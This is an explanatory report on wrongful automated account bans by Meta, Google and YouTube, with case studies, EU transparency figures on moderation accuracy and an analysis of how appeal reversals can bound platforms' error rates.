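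Meta can suspend a Facebook account for increasing periods as strikes accumulate. It told the Board that its only intermediate penalty on Instagram is blocking the user from broadcasting live. It had done this to the user in the case ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so a smaller account can go from warnings to a permanent ban with no effective penalty in between. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period, and using long but temporary suspensions for some grave violations. Temporary penalties would also help innocent users, because a 30-day suspension ends even if nobody notices the mistake.

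Instagram users often report being "suspended", which is usually the first stage of a ban. If they appeal and lose, the closure becomes permanent.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Many also said that the decisions appeared to be automatic, with no human oversight even on appeal. The Board did not investigate their cases. People who felt wronged had the most reason to write, so the comments show what users complain about but not how often Meta makes mistakes.

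The case was a pilot, so the Board set out principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. The Board also has no authority to hear ordinary users' appeals against bans, and could review this one only because Meta asked it to.

### How one ban spreads to other accounts

Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the man who threatened the journalist, two of which had targeted her too. Disabling linked accounts makes sense with an abuser, who could otherwise continue from a second account. But when the original ban is a mistake, the same practice wrongly disables the linked accounts as well.

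Michelle DeMelo, a Canadian who works in digital marketing, had linked her personal Instagram account to several business pages. When Meta suspended the personal account in June 2025, she lost all the pages too, according to the BBC's *There is a problem*. Meta restored them a day after the BBC asked about her case. The BBC does not report whether a person at Meta had looked at any of the pages.

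In May 2026, Meta removed the Facebook account of Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, and then suspended two linked Instagram accounts, one for a podcast and the other for a service that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta's email gave him no specific reason. Soza Martínez blames an automated decision, but Meta has not confirmed this.

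Linking accounts raises both the chance of losing each one and the number lost at once. Suppose someone has five accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrongful ban in a given year. If the accounts are separate, the owner loses an average of 0.005 accounts a year. If a ban on any one closes all five, the chance of losing everything is about 0.5% a year, and the average loss is 0.025 accounts, five times as many.

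When a platform reverses a mistaken suspension, it doesn't always restore linked accounts. An American who commented on the Oversight Board's case said that Meta had suspended their Facebook account over an old post that software had wrongly flagged as child sexual exploitation. Meta admitted the error and restored the post and the account. The linked Instagram account remained disabled, and the user said they had no way to appeal.

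### The false accusations of 2025

In June 2025, Meta admitted that it had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups, the pages where people with a shared interest post together, because of a "technical error". One was a group for memes about insects and other bugs, with more than 680,000 members. Its founder said that Meta had removed it under the rule on dangerous organisations and individuals. The administrator of another group, with 3.5 million members, said that Meta told him, "Our technology made a mistake suspending your group." Meta has rarely blamed its software for such mistakes, and it didn't explain this fault or say whether anyone had checked the suspensions. The BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that Meta said it had seen no significant increase in mistakes elsewhere.

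Many users said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation when they had posted nothing of the kind. Instagram suspended David (not his real name), from Aberdeen in Scotland, on that ground on 4 June. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to a BBC report that Muffett (2025) reposted in *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*. Natalia, a nurse in a children's intensive care unit in California, received the same accusation on 2 July, according to a television report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. It is unclear from either report whether a person reviewed the account.

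Meta seldom identified the offending post, so users had to guess. Lucia, a 21-year-old Texan whose name the BBC also changed, wondered whether software had misjudged her age or her friend's in a photo of them in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case but gave no explanation.

More than 500 people told the BBC about wrongful bans, and over 36,000 signed a petition accusing Meta of wrongly banning accounts, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta often reversed bans when the BBC asked about them. These reversals are good evidence that some of the bans were mistakes, but they don't show what share of all bans were wrong, because journalists choose the most convincing cases to send to a company.

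Meta's denial of a wider problem and the many complaints could both be accurate, because removing accounts on a large scale can produce many mistakes without any rise in the error rate. In July 2025, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Even if 99% of those removals were correct, 6,350 people would have lost an account because of a false accusation.

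### When a reviewer agrees with the software

Ryan, a former teacher from London whose name the BBC changed, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 over alleged child sexual exploitation. He spent a month appealing. In June, as the BBC understands it, a human moderator rechecked the case and concluded that Ryan had broken the rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. A few hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account. He regained the Facebook account two days later, but not the Instagram account.

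It is not known how Ryan's account first came to Meta's attention. If the BBC is right about the moderator, a person looked and made the same mistake, so this was not simply a case of software acting without human review.

The best-documented case is Google's ban on a father in San Francisco. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times*, who called him Mark, reported it in August 2022. In February 2021, Mark's toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked the family to send photographs for a doctor to look at before a video appointment. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures.

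Google's software had flagged the photographs with a classifier because they were new and could not be matched to known images. Human reviewers also checked them, and Google told Hill that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. Mark explained the medical reason for the photographs in his appeal, but Google rejected the appeal. The company also said that a later search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment.

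Google never accepted that the ban was a mistake under its own rules. But if the pictures were what Mark and the medical records indicated, the reviewers, like the software, saw them without the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis that explained them. Human review is likely to prevent this kind of mistake only if the reviewer can ask the user for an explanation before closing the account.

### The bans of 2026 and Meta's reply

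In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. Meta never identified the offending post, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*.

Hanson was one of several people whose bans the *New York Times* investigated that July. Another was Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that hackers had taken control of the accounts and that Meta restored them only after the newspaper intervened.

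Rodney's case shows that a ban can punish the wrong person even when the software judges the content correctly. If hackers post something illegal, the post does break the rules, but the account's owner didn't write it. To prevent this mistake, Meta would have to notice that someone else had taken over the account, which a better content classifier wouldn't do.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. This indicates that automated tools were responsible for the bans, but it doesn't settle whether a reviewer also saw any of the accounts before Meta closed them.

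The 13% figure is harder to interpret because "mistakes" may include missed violations. If it does, Meta's tools could make fewer mistakes overall while banning more innocent people.

| | Human staff | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 300 | 330 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 70 |
| Wrongful actions | 20 | 34 |
| All mistakes | 120 | 104 |

In this invented example, the tools catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes, as Roberts said, but they take 70% more wrongful actions. With different starting figures, wrongful actions would fall. People outside Meta can't tell which has happened unless the company publishes the two kinds of error separately.

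Roberts also compared the new tools with people, although his defence was that older tools had caused these bans. To support that defence, Meta would need to compare the new tools with the old ones, specifically on bans. Even if the new tools are much better, introducing them doesn't by itself reopen accounts that the old ones closed.

The bans continued after the newspaper's investigation. On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto found that Meta had closed her 20-year-old Facebook account and her Instagram accounts. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian news reports, says that she never learned which rule her Facebook account had broken. She could reach only chatbots, and it is not known whether a person made the decision.

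Meta said an automated security system mistakenly suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition in October. About an hour later, an automated review decided that the suspension was wrong and restored the account, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). Meta had first said that the coalition was posting too often. The coalition disputed this, saying it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

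Critics suspect political bias. Legum lists several recent errors that affected opponents of President Trump, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting a resort planned by his son-in-law. Meta said it had disabled those accounts by mistake. Ströbele Romero reports similar accusations about bans on queer and progressive accounts. Such lists can justify an investigation, but establishing bias would require comparable figures for other accounts. A pattern could also arise without political intent if protest groups behave in ways that security software mistakes for spam.

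### YouTube's terminations in November 2025

YouTube faced similar complaints in November 2025. Enderman, a technology YouTuber with about 350,000 subscribers, first lost a second channel. YouTube said it was linked to another channel that had received three copyright strikes, but Enderman knew of no connection, according to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*. YouTube then removed Enderman's main channel too, but later reinstated it.

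Enderman lost a channel because of strikes against someone else, and blamed an automated system. YouTube says it uses both software and people to find channels related to a banned one, so it is unclear whether software or a person made this link.

On 13 November, YouTube removed animator Nani Josh's channel, which had 650,000 subscribers, for spam and scams. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reports Josh's claims that every video was original and that YouTube rejected the appeal within five minutes. The quick rejection suggests automation but doesn't prove it, since a reviewer can recognise an obvious spam channel in five minutes. Original videos can still violate YouTube's spam rules, which also cover uploading large amounts of low-value material.

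YouTube, however, says its staff spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts about bans, and the channels concerned, outside the usual appeals process. They upheld the vast majority of the bans, overturned only a handful and found no bugs, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. The channels that stayed banned included some that copied other people's videos with minimal changes or misled viewers into clicking on outside links.

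This review is better evidence than a collection of complaints, because it also counts the complaints that YouTube thought were unfounded. If the company overturned ten bans out of 300, for example, only about 3% of the people who complained publicly had a good case. But YouTube was judging its own decisions and gave no exact numbers. It has also admitted individual mistakes. One creator with more than 100,000 subscribers lost a channel over a comment the creator had written at age 13 on a different account. YouTube later apologised and called the ban "a mistake on our end", according to Search Engine Journal. Public reports don't show whether software or a person made the mistake.

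### What people lose

Many people use a social media account as their only archive. Ault compared her loss to a house fire, because her Facebook account held two decades of memories. Some commenters on the Oversight Board's case said they couldn't download their content after they were banned. A user who keeps copies elsewhere can recover the photographs, but not the comments and conversations around them.

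Contacts are even harder to back up. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to private Facebook support groups for 12 days in June 2025. He told the BBC that advice from members had changed other patients' treatment. Restoring access can't replace advice that a patient needed during the ban. The BBC did not report whether a person reviewed his ban.

Businesses also lose income while they wait. Yassmine Boussihmed spent five years building an Instagram following for her dress shop in the Netherlands. When Meta banned her in April 2025, she lost more than 5,000 followers and some of her clients. Meta restored the account months later, after the BBC sent questions, but did not say who or what had decided to ban her.

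YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* bars a banned creator from owning or creating any other channel, and from appearing repeatedly or prominently on someone else's. The creator stops earning money from YouTube, which may also withhold earnings it has not yet paid. In October 2025, YouTube began letting some banned creators apply for a new channel after a year, but the new channel starts with no subscribers.

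A ban can also cut off services that have nothing to do with the alleged violation. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer whom Meta banned three times, lost access to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The Next Web points out that many Europeans use it to arrange work and childcare. Mark lost his email and mobile phone number because Google provided both. Without them, he could not receive the security codes he needed to sign in to accounts with other companies.

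Friends and colleagues may guess at the reason when an account vanishes. DeMelo said that people thought she had blocked them. After Meta closed the Instagram page of PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, festivals began to question the platform's stability, and some stopped replying. The founder, Ann Austin, paid for Meta's subscription service to speak to a person, but the one employee she reached couldn't help. That conversation doesn't show whether anyone had reviewed the ban.

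The most damaging accusation is child sexual exploitation. Natalia works with children, and Lucia hoped to become a lawyer in juvenile justice. Neither reported losing a job, but both had reason to fear what an employer might think. Ryan worried that the police would come to his door.

That fear has some basis. American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which can pass the reports to the police. The BBC doesn't report that police contacted Ryan or the others it interviewed, but San Francisco police did investigate Mark. They used a search warrant to obtain his searches, location history, messages and photographs from Google. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because Google had disabled his phone number and email address. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark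 sent it the police report that cleared him.

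## How often are automated decisions wrong, and who can check?

Someone who wins back an account can't tell from that one case how often the platform makes mistakes. In the European Union, the largest platforms must now report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems under a common template. The first reports cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures from eight social media platforms. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

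| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Below 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
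| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube adverts | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The table can't be used to judge which platform moderates best, because the platforms can't have run the same test. Taken at face value, the figures mean that X makes two mistakes in every 1,000 automated removals and YouTube makes about 137. They also mean that Facebook's software misses almost half of all violations and YouTube's misses nearly all of them.

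### Different tests behind the same words

The base rate, the share of tested items that broke the rules, links the three measures. With a base rate *b*, recall *r* and precision *P*, missed violations make up *b*(1 − *r*) of all items and wrongful removals make up *br*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together they must equal the share of items that the software got wrong, which is 1 minus the accuracy *A*. So

*b* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

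TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the items in its test broke the rules. Far fewer ordinary uploads do, so TikTok probably tested its software on videos already suspected of violations. High precision is much easier to achieve on such a set. The 93.8% recall would also exclude violations outside that set, so it wouldn't mean that TikTok finds 94% of all violations on its platform. Facebook's figures imply that 1% or less of the items in its test broke the rules, which is closer to ordinary content and makes the test harder.

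Snapchat's figures of 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same decisions. With that precision and recall, at most about 11% of decisions can be wrong, but an accuracy of 84% means that 16% were. Snapchat may have used different sets of decisions, averaged the figures in different ways or made a mistake.

YouTube's figures fit a test of 10 million items, of which about 108,000 broke the rules. The software would have removed about 162 of those, along with 26 items that broke no rules. A system that removed nothing would also have been 98.92% accurate.

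Recall may be this low because YouTube counted only violations that software removed by itself. According to Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, YouTube's software detects most violations but sends suspicious videos to reviewers, and acts automatically only in some cases. Suppose 100,000 videos break the rules, and the software finds 95,000, removes 150 itself and passes the rest to reviewers. Its recall would be 95% for detection but 0.15% for fully automated removal.

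The explanation that the software removes almost nothing by itself is hard to reconcile with YouTube's own report for late 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that the report describes far more automated moderation than YouTube's entries in the EU's public database do. The same company's recall figure for adverts is 99.96%, so the two teams may have calculated recall differently.

The EU template allows such differences. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, it calls for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because recall also depends on the violations that stayed up, and each platform has to decide where to look for those.

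### The database and the reports disagree

Calculating an error rate also requires a reliable count of decisions. The platforms give two counts, one in the public database of statements of reasons and one in their own reports. The table compares them for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Public database | Platform's own report |
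|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The two columns should match, but for YouTube they differ by a factor of about 176. If YouTube had reversed 10,000 of these decisions, that would be about 6% of the total by the first count and 0.03% by the second.

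For actions that followed a report of illegal content, some of the gaps are in the opposite direction. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 of these in the database but listed only 2,961 in its own report. X listed 388,095 in its report but filed none that can be identified as such in the database. X marked nearly all the entries it did file as decisions made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

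They can't tell which source is right or why the two differ. Platforms may count in different ways, interpret the rules differently or make mistakes, and separate teams may prepare the two sets of figures. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion entries from the months around the 2024 European elections and found that the problems researchers had reported at the database's launch persisted a year later.

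### Three ways to measure accuracy

EU law doesn't define "accuracy", and Agarwal and colleagues identify three readings that would satisfy the law. A platform can count how many automated decisions it later reversed, have people re-review a random sample of decisions, or describe its safeguards without giving a number, which leaves outsiders nothing to test.

Meta uses reversals to estimate how often its automated decisions are wrong. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025, meaning that Meta later restored 4.1% of what its software had acted against. Meta calls this an approximate indicator because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts stay down.

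Suppose software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and users win 10,000 appeals. If only reversed removals count as errors, the software's accuracy is 99%. Reviewing a random sample of the removals would give a figure of about 90%. If the platform started rejecting every appeal, the first figure would rise to 100%, even though the software would be no more accurate and users would be worse off.

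If a platform calculates its accuracy from successful appeals, outsiders can't use appeals data to check it. When the reported accuracy is 99%, dividing successful appeals by removals will always give 1%, however many mistakes the platform made. Meta's precision figure of 96% for late 2025 may have been calculated this way, since it is almost exactly 100% minus the earlier overturn rate of 4.1%, though the match could be a coincidence.

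In a single report, Google used a different measure for each of three products. For Google Maps, people re-reviewed a random sample of contributions and agreed with the software on 88% of them. For adverts, Google reported overturning 0.17% of automated decisions after human review. For YouTube, it reported that 0.14–0.15% of views in the second quarter of 2025 went to rule-breaking videos, a measure that leaves out wrongful removals. These figures can't be compared as error rates, and Maps may look by far the worst only because it had the most demanding test.

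Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also gives a worldwide figure, called enforcement precision, of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. At 91%, nine of every hundred actions are wrong, more than twice as many as Facebook's EU figure for late 2025 implies. The two figures cover different regions and periods, and perhaps different kinds of decision, so the gap doesn't show that Facebook became less accurate.

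### What successful appeals can prove

Successful appeals are a poor estimate of how many mistakes a platform makes, but they can establish a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues develop this argument mathematically. Let *D* be the number of automated removals, *F* the number that were wrong and *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then

*R* ≤ *F*.

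*R* can't be larger than *F*, no matter who appeals, but it may be far smaller if only journalists and lawyers do.

Suppose a platform declares in advance that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. Anyone with these figures can calculate that at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, which is over the platform's limit, without reviewing a sample of posts.

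The platform might reply that some of the reversals were themselves mistakes. If ε is the share of reversals that didn't correct a real error, then *F* is at least (1 − ε)*R*. With a declared limit *L*, the platform has exceeded it if

(1 − ε)*R*/*D* > *L*.

Here that holds as long as ε, the share of granted appeals that should have failed, is below 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. To defend its record, the platform would have to argue that ε is at least that high.

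The test can also show that the platform has exceeded its limit before all appeals are decided. The number of reversals can only grow, so the result is final at the 30,001st reversal, when about 64% of the eventual total has been made.

The argument depends on assumptions about the records, and each can fail in practice.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Every reversal concerns one of the removals in *D* | The platform counts this quarter's reversals, some of which concern last quarter's removals |
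| Each removal counts once | Two complaints about one post produce two recorded reversals |
| The appeal uses the same evidence, rules and standard | The user supplies new information, or appeal reviewers restore posts whenever they are in doubt |
| No more than a share ε of reversals are unjustified | Many restorations are gestures of goodwill |
| The platform fixed the limit in advance for these removals | The limit was only a long-term goal |

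Agarwal and colleagues think an apparent breach is most likely caused by a mismatch between the records of removals and reversals, so they would check for that first. A mismatch would be worth finding anyway, because it would mean that the platform can't identify the decisions its published precision figure covers.

A small number of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes. Two platforms could each remove a million posts and reverse 5,000 removals, even if one made 5,000 mistakes and the other made 200,000. This would happen if users successfully appealed every mistaken removal on the first platform but only one in forty on the second. A platform can also reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes. And if its software and its appeal reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the reviewers will reject appeals that should succeed.

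The same reasoning gives a maximum for recall. A post is a missed violation if a user reports it and the platform agrees that it should have removed it. If software makes a million removals and the platform confirms 140,000 misses, recall can't exceed 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. The software would then have fallen short of a 95% target. The calculation fails if the removal count, *D*, leaves out violations that the platform removed by some other route.

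Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing reversals with the platform's own sampled audit, instead of a declared limit, can't detect bad moderation. If the software gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the number of mistakes the audit allows for also rises, and reversals stay below it. Reversals exceed that number only if the audit or one of the assumptions is wrong, so the comparison is useful as a test of the measurement.

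European law doesn't require platforms to declare an error limit in advance, so the main test can't currently be applied. Reversed decisions can still be used to set an upper bound on a platform's precision. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years.

### Applying the bound to real figures

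YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2020. If all those reinstatements were correct, at most 98.6% of the removals were correct. If YouTube had promised an error rate of no more than 1%, it would have broken that promise unless at least about 29% of the reinstatements were mistaken.

A promise to keep the error rate within 3% would have been impossible to disprove, because users appealed only 2.9% of the removals. YouTube would have stayed within the limit even if it had granted every appeal. The figures also combine decisions by people and software, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in the previous quarter. They therefore give only a rough minimum error rate for the period, and no separate minimum for automated decisions.

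Meta's 2025 figures suit the method much better. Meta counted how many of its automated actions from January to June it had reversed by the end of July, so the counts of actions and reversals cover the same decisions. It reversed 20.3% of the actions on ordinary Facebook posts in Dutch. If those reversals corrected real mistakes, precision in Dutch was at most 79.7%. It could have been 95% only if about three quarters of the reversals were unjustified. In Italian, Meta reversed 23.1%, so the maximum under the same assumption is 76.9%.

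The lowest rate for any of the 24 EU languages was 5.9%, higher than the overall rate of 4.1%. An average can't normally be lower than all its parts, so the overall rate must include decisions that the language rates leave out. It covers Instagram, and it may also cover accounts. Facebook closed about 109 million accounts in the EU in those six months, nearly all of them automatically, and restored only 0.8% as many after complaints. Large numbers of fake accounts could keep the overall rate low even if Dutch and Italian speakers lost many legitimate posts.

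### Who suffers more of the mistakes

The table compares Meta's reversal rates with the accuracy that Google measured on Maps by re-reviewing samples, both for the first half of 2025.

| Language | Facebook: automated removals later reversed | Google Maps: automated decisions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 72% |
| Italian | 23.1% | 90% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 91% |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 89% |
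| German | 18.5% | 89% |
| English | 10.7% | 93% |
| Greek | 9.1% | 94% |
| Irish | 6.3% | 76% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 86% |

Maltese does worst on both services, which fits the common view that software handles small languages badly. Irish fits that view only on Maps. Facebook's low reversal rate for Irish could mean that the software makes few mistakes in that language, or that few people who post in it appeal. Agarwal and colleagues warn against using their method as evidence of fairness because it gives less protection to groups that appeal less.

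Google's samples avoid that problem but are small. The margin of error for Maltese runs from 64% to 79%, which suggests a sample of roughly 140 contributions. That is enough to show that the software did worse in Maltese than in English, where the range is 87% to 96%. But Google listed no Maps reviewers for Maltese or Irish. Separate staff may have judged the samples, perhaps with translation tools, and their mistakes could account for some of the difference.

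The best-known figure on unequal error concerns Arabic. In 2021, the press reported, based on internal documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) calls this a "jarring statistic". It probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts deleted as terrorist content were non-violent, a precision of 23%. It could also mean that Facebook deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts, but that is less plausible because it would have left very little Arabic on the site. The figure is several years old and covers one rule, so it can't be applied to Meta's current systems.

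Moderation errors can differ by language when a platform invests more in some languages than others. The consultancy BSR reported in 2022 that, during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed more posts in Arabic and left up more violating posts in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. If a platform has a classifier for only one side's language, its wrongful automated removals will affect that side, even if nobody intends it.

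Precision figures count all wrongful removals equally, but some of the lost posts are evidence of crimes, like the Syrian human-rights footage that disappeared from YouTube in 2020. Google acknowledges that algorithms can't always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human-rights footage. In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the online posts and videos it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11% had disappeared. Uploaders may have deleted some of these themselves, so the 11% doesn't measure wrongful removals.

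Error rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. Models trained on these tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the human labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

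Newer models still have the problem. Every system in Chance and Chang's 2026 audit did worst on slurs reclaimed within Black communities. Like the 2019 study, the audit tested models outside a platform, so it can show that a group faces a higher risk but not how many of its posts platforms have removed.

### Are people any better?

A platform's software could make many mistakes and still be more accurate than its human reviewers. The EU figures can't be used to compare the two, because the reporting template includes precision and recall only for automated systems. X, for example, reports a precision of 99.8% for its software but gives no equivalent figure for its reviewers.

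Meta could publish the data behind its claim that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff. According to its 2025 report on Facebook, the company regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers.

The same report allows a rough comparison between the types of violation Meta leaves mostly to software and those it leaves mostly to people. The figures are for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

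| Reason for removal | Share removed by software | Posts restored after appeal, relative to removals |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 7.6% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 2.8% |

Software made nearly all the decisions in both the best and the worst category, so the type of violation seems to matter more than whether software or a person decides. Spammers also have little reason to appeal, while people who posted a breastfeeding photo or a painting may feel strongly enough to do so. Some of the restored posts had been removed before the period began. The table doesn't show that software is always worse or always better than people.

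Tests against human judgement also cannot show that software is more accurate than the people it is compared with. For Maps, Google assumes that the human evaluation is correct and counts every disagreement as an error by the software. If the evaluators are wrong about 5% of posts, a perfect system will score 95%, and a system that copies all their mistakes will score 100%.

A fair comparison would give the same random posts to the software and to reviewers working at their normal speed. Experts with more time would then judge each post without knowing what either had decided. Majumdar and colleagues came close to this in their study of Bluesky, but they used the human labels as the standard and didn't measure how often a platform's working reviewers would have disagreed with those labels.

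### Who can check

Outsiders can use the EU's public database to count a platform's removals in a category such as hate speech, but they can't re-judge the decisions, because the database leaves out the posts to protect privacy. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) note in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the category label is therefore the main clue to what happened, and that over 99.8% of entries cite only a breach of the platform's own terms.

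*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks. The first compares the platforms' reports with the database, as Trujillo and colleagues later did on a large scale. Because platforms write both, this check can reveal contradictions but not mistakes that appear in neither. The second compares the database with the platform's original posts and records, which EU law allows regulators and approved researchers to request. This could reveal wrongful removals, but researchers have found the request forms unclear, the eligibility rules too strict and the platforms slow to answer.

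Auditors have better access. EU law requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, and the accounting firm EY examined Google's services for the year to May 2025. But auditors checking whether a company meets its legal duties don't have to re-judge a random sample of its removals, and without doing so they can't calculate an error rate.

Independent dispute bodies review individual posts, but only those that users bring to them, and they depend on the platform to supply the material. In October 2025 one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, complained that platforms weren't cooperating enough and singled out YouTube, according to AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

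## How much of the damage do appeals repair?

For an appeal to correct a wrongful removal, the user must notice the removal, be able to appeal and decide to do so. A competent reviewer must then examine the case and rule for the user, and the platform must restore the post while it still matters. If 20% of wrongly affected users appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 16% of the mistakes (0.2 × 0.8). The table shows what happens to 1,000 hypothetical wrongful removals at each step.

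| Step | Share that get through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices | 80% | 800 |
| The platform allows an appeal | 75% | 600 |
| The user appeals | 33% | 200 |
| A competent reviewer examines the case | 90% | 180 |
| The user wins | 89% | 160 |
| The platform restores the post in time | 75% | 120 |

These rates also lead to 160 successful appeals, or 16%, but only 120 posts return in time. Better reviewing would raise the number of successful appeals to at most 200, even if every appeal succeeded, whereas doubling the number of people who appeal would raise it to 320.

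Most of the rates needed to measure how much damage appeals repair are unknown. Platforms publish how many appeals they receive and how many they grant, but not how many of the rejected ones deserved to succeed. A platform could calculate the share of wrongly affected users who appeal only if it knew which removals were wrong, including those nobody contested.

Meta's figures allow a rough guess. They indicate that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook in mid-2026 were correct, so about 9% were wrong. In the EU in early 2025, Meta reversed 4.1% of its automated actions. If both figures described the same actions and every reversal was justified, Meta would have reversed about 46% of its mistakes. But the figures come from different years and regions, so the true share could be very different.

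### Complaints to the platforms

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent tally of the platforms' reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decision in 17.7 million of these cases, or 39%.

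| Service | Complaints | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

The overall reversal rate of 39% includes online shops, which raise the average. For TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube together, the rate was about 35%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but reported no outcomes, so the 39% excludes them.

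YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that its users file weaker complaints or that it rejects more valid ones. A reversal can also take a post down, because people who reported a post can complain when a platform leaves it up.

These reversal rates are compatible with the 96% precision that Facebook reported for the same half-year. Suppose software removes a million posts with 96% precision, so 40,000 removals are wrong. In the table, every appeal against a wrongful removal succeeds and every other appeal fails.

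| | Many users appeal | Few users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 30,000 | 6,000 |
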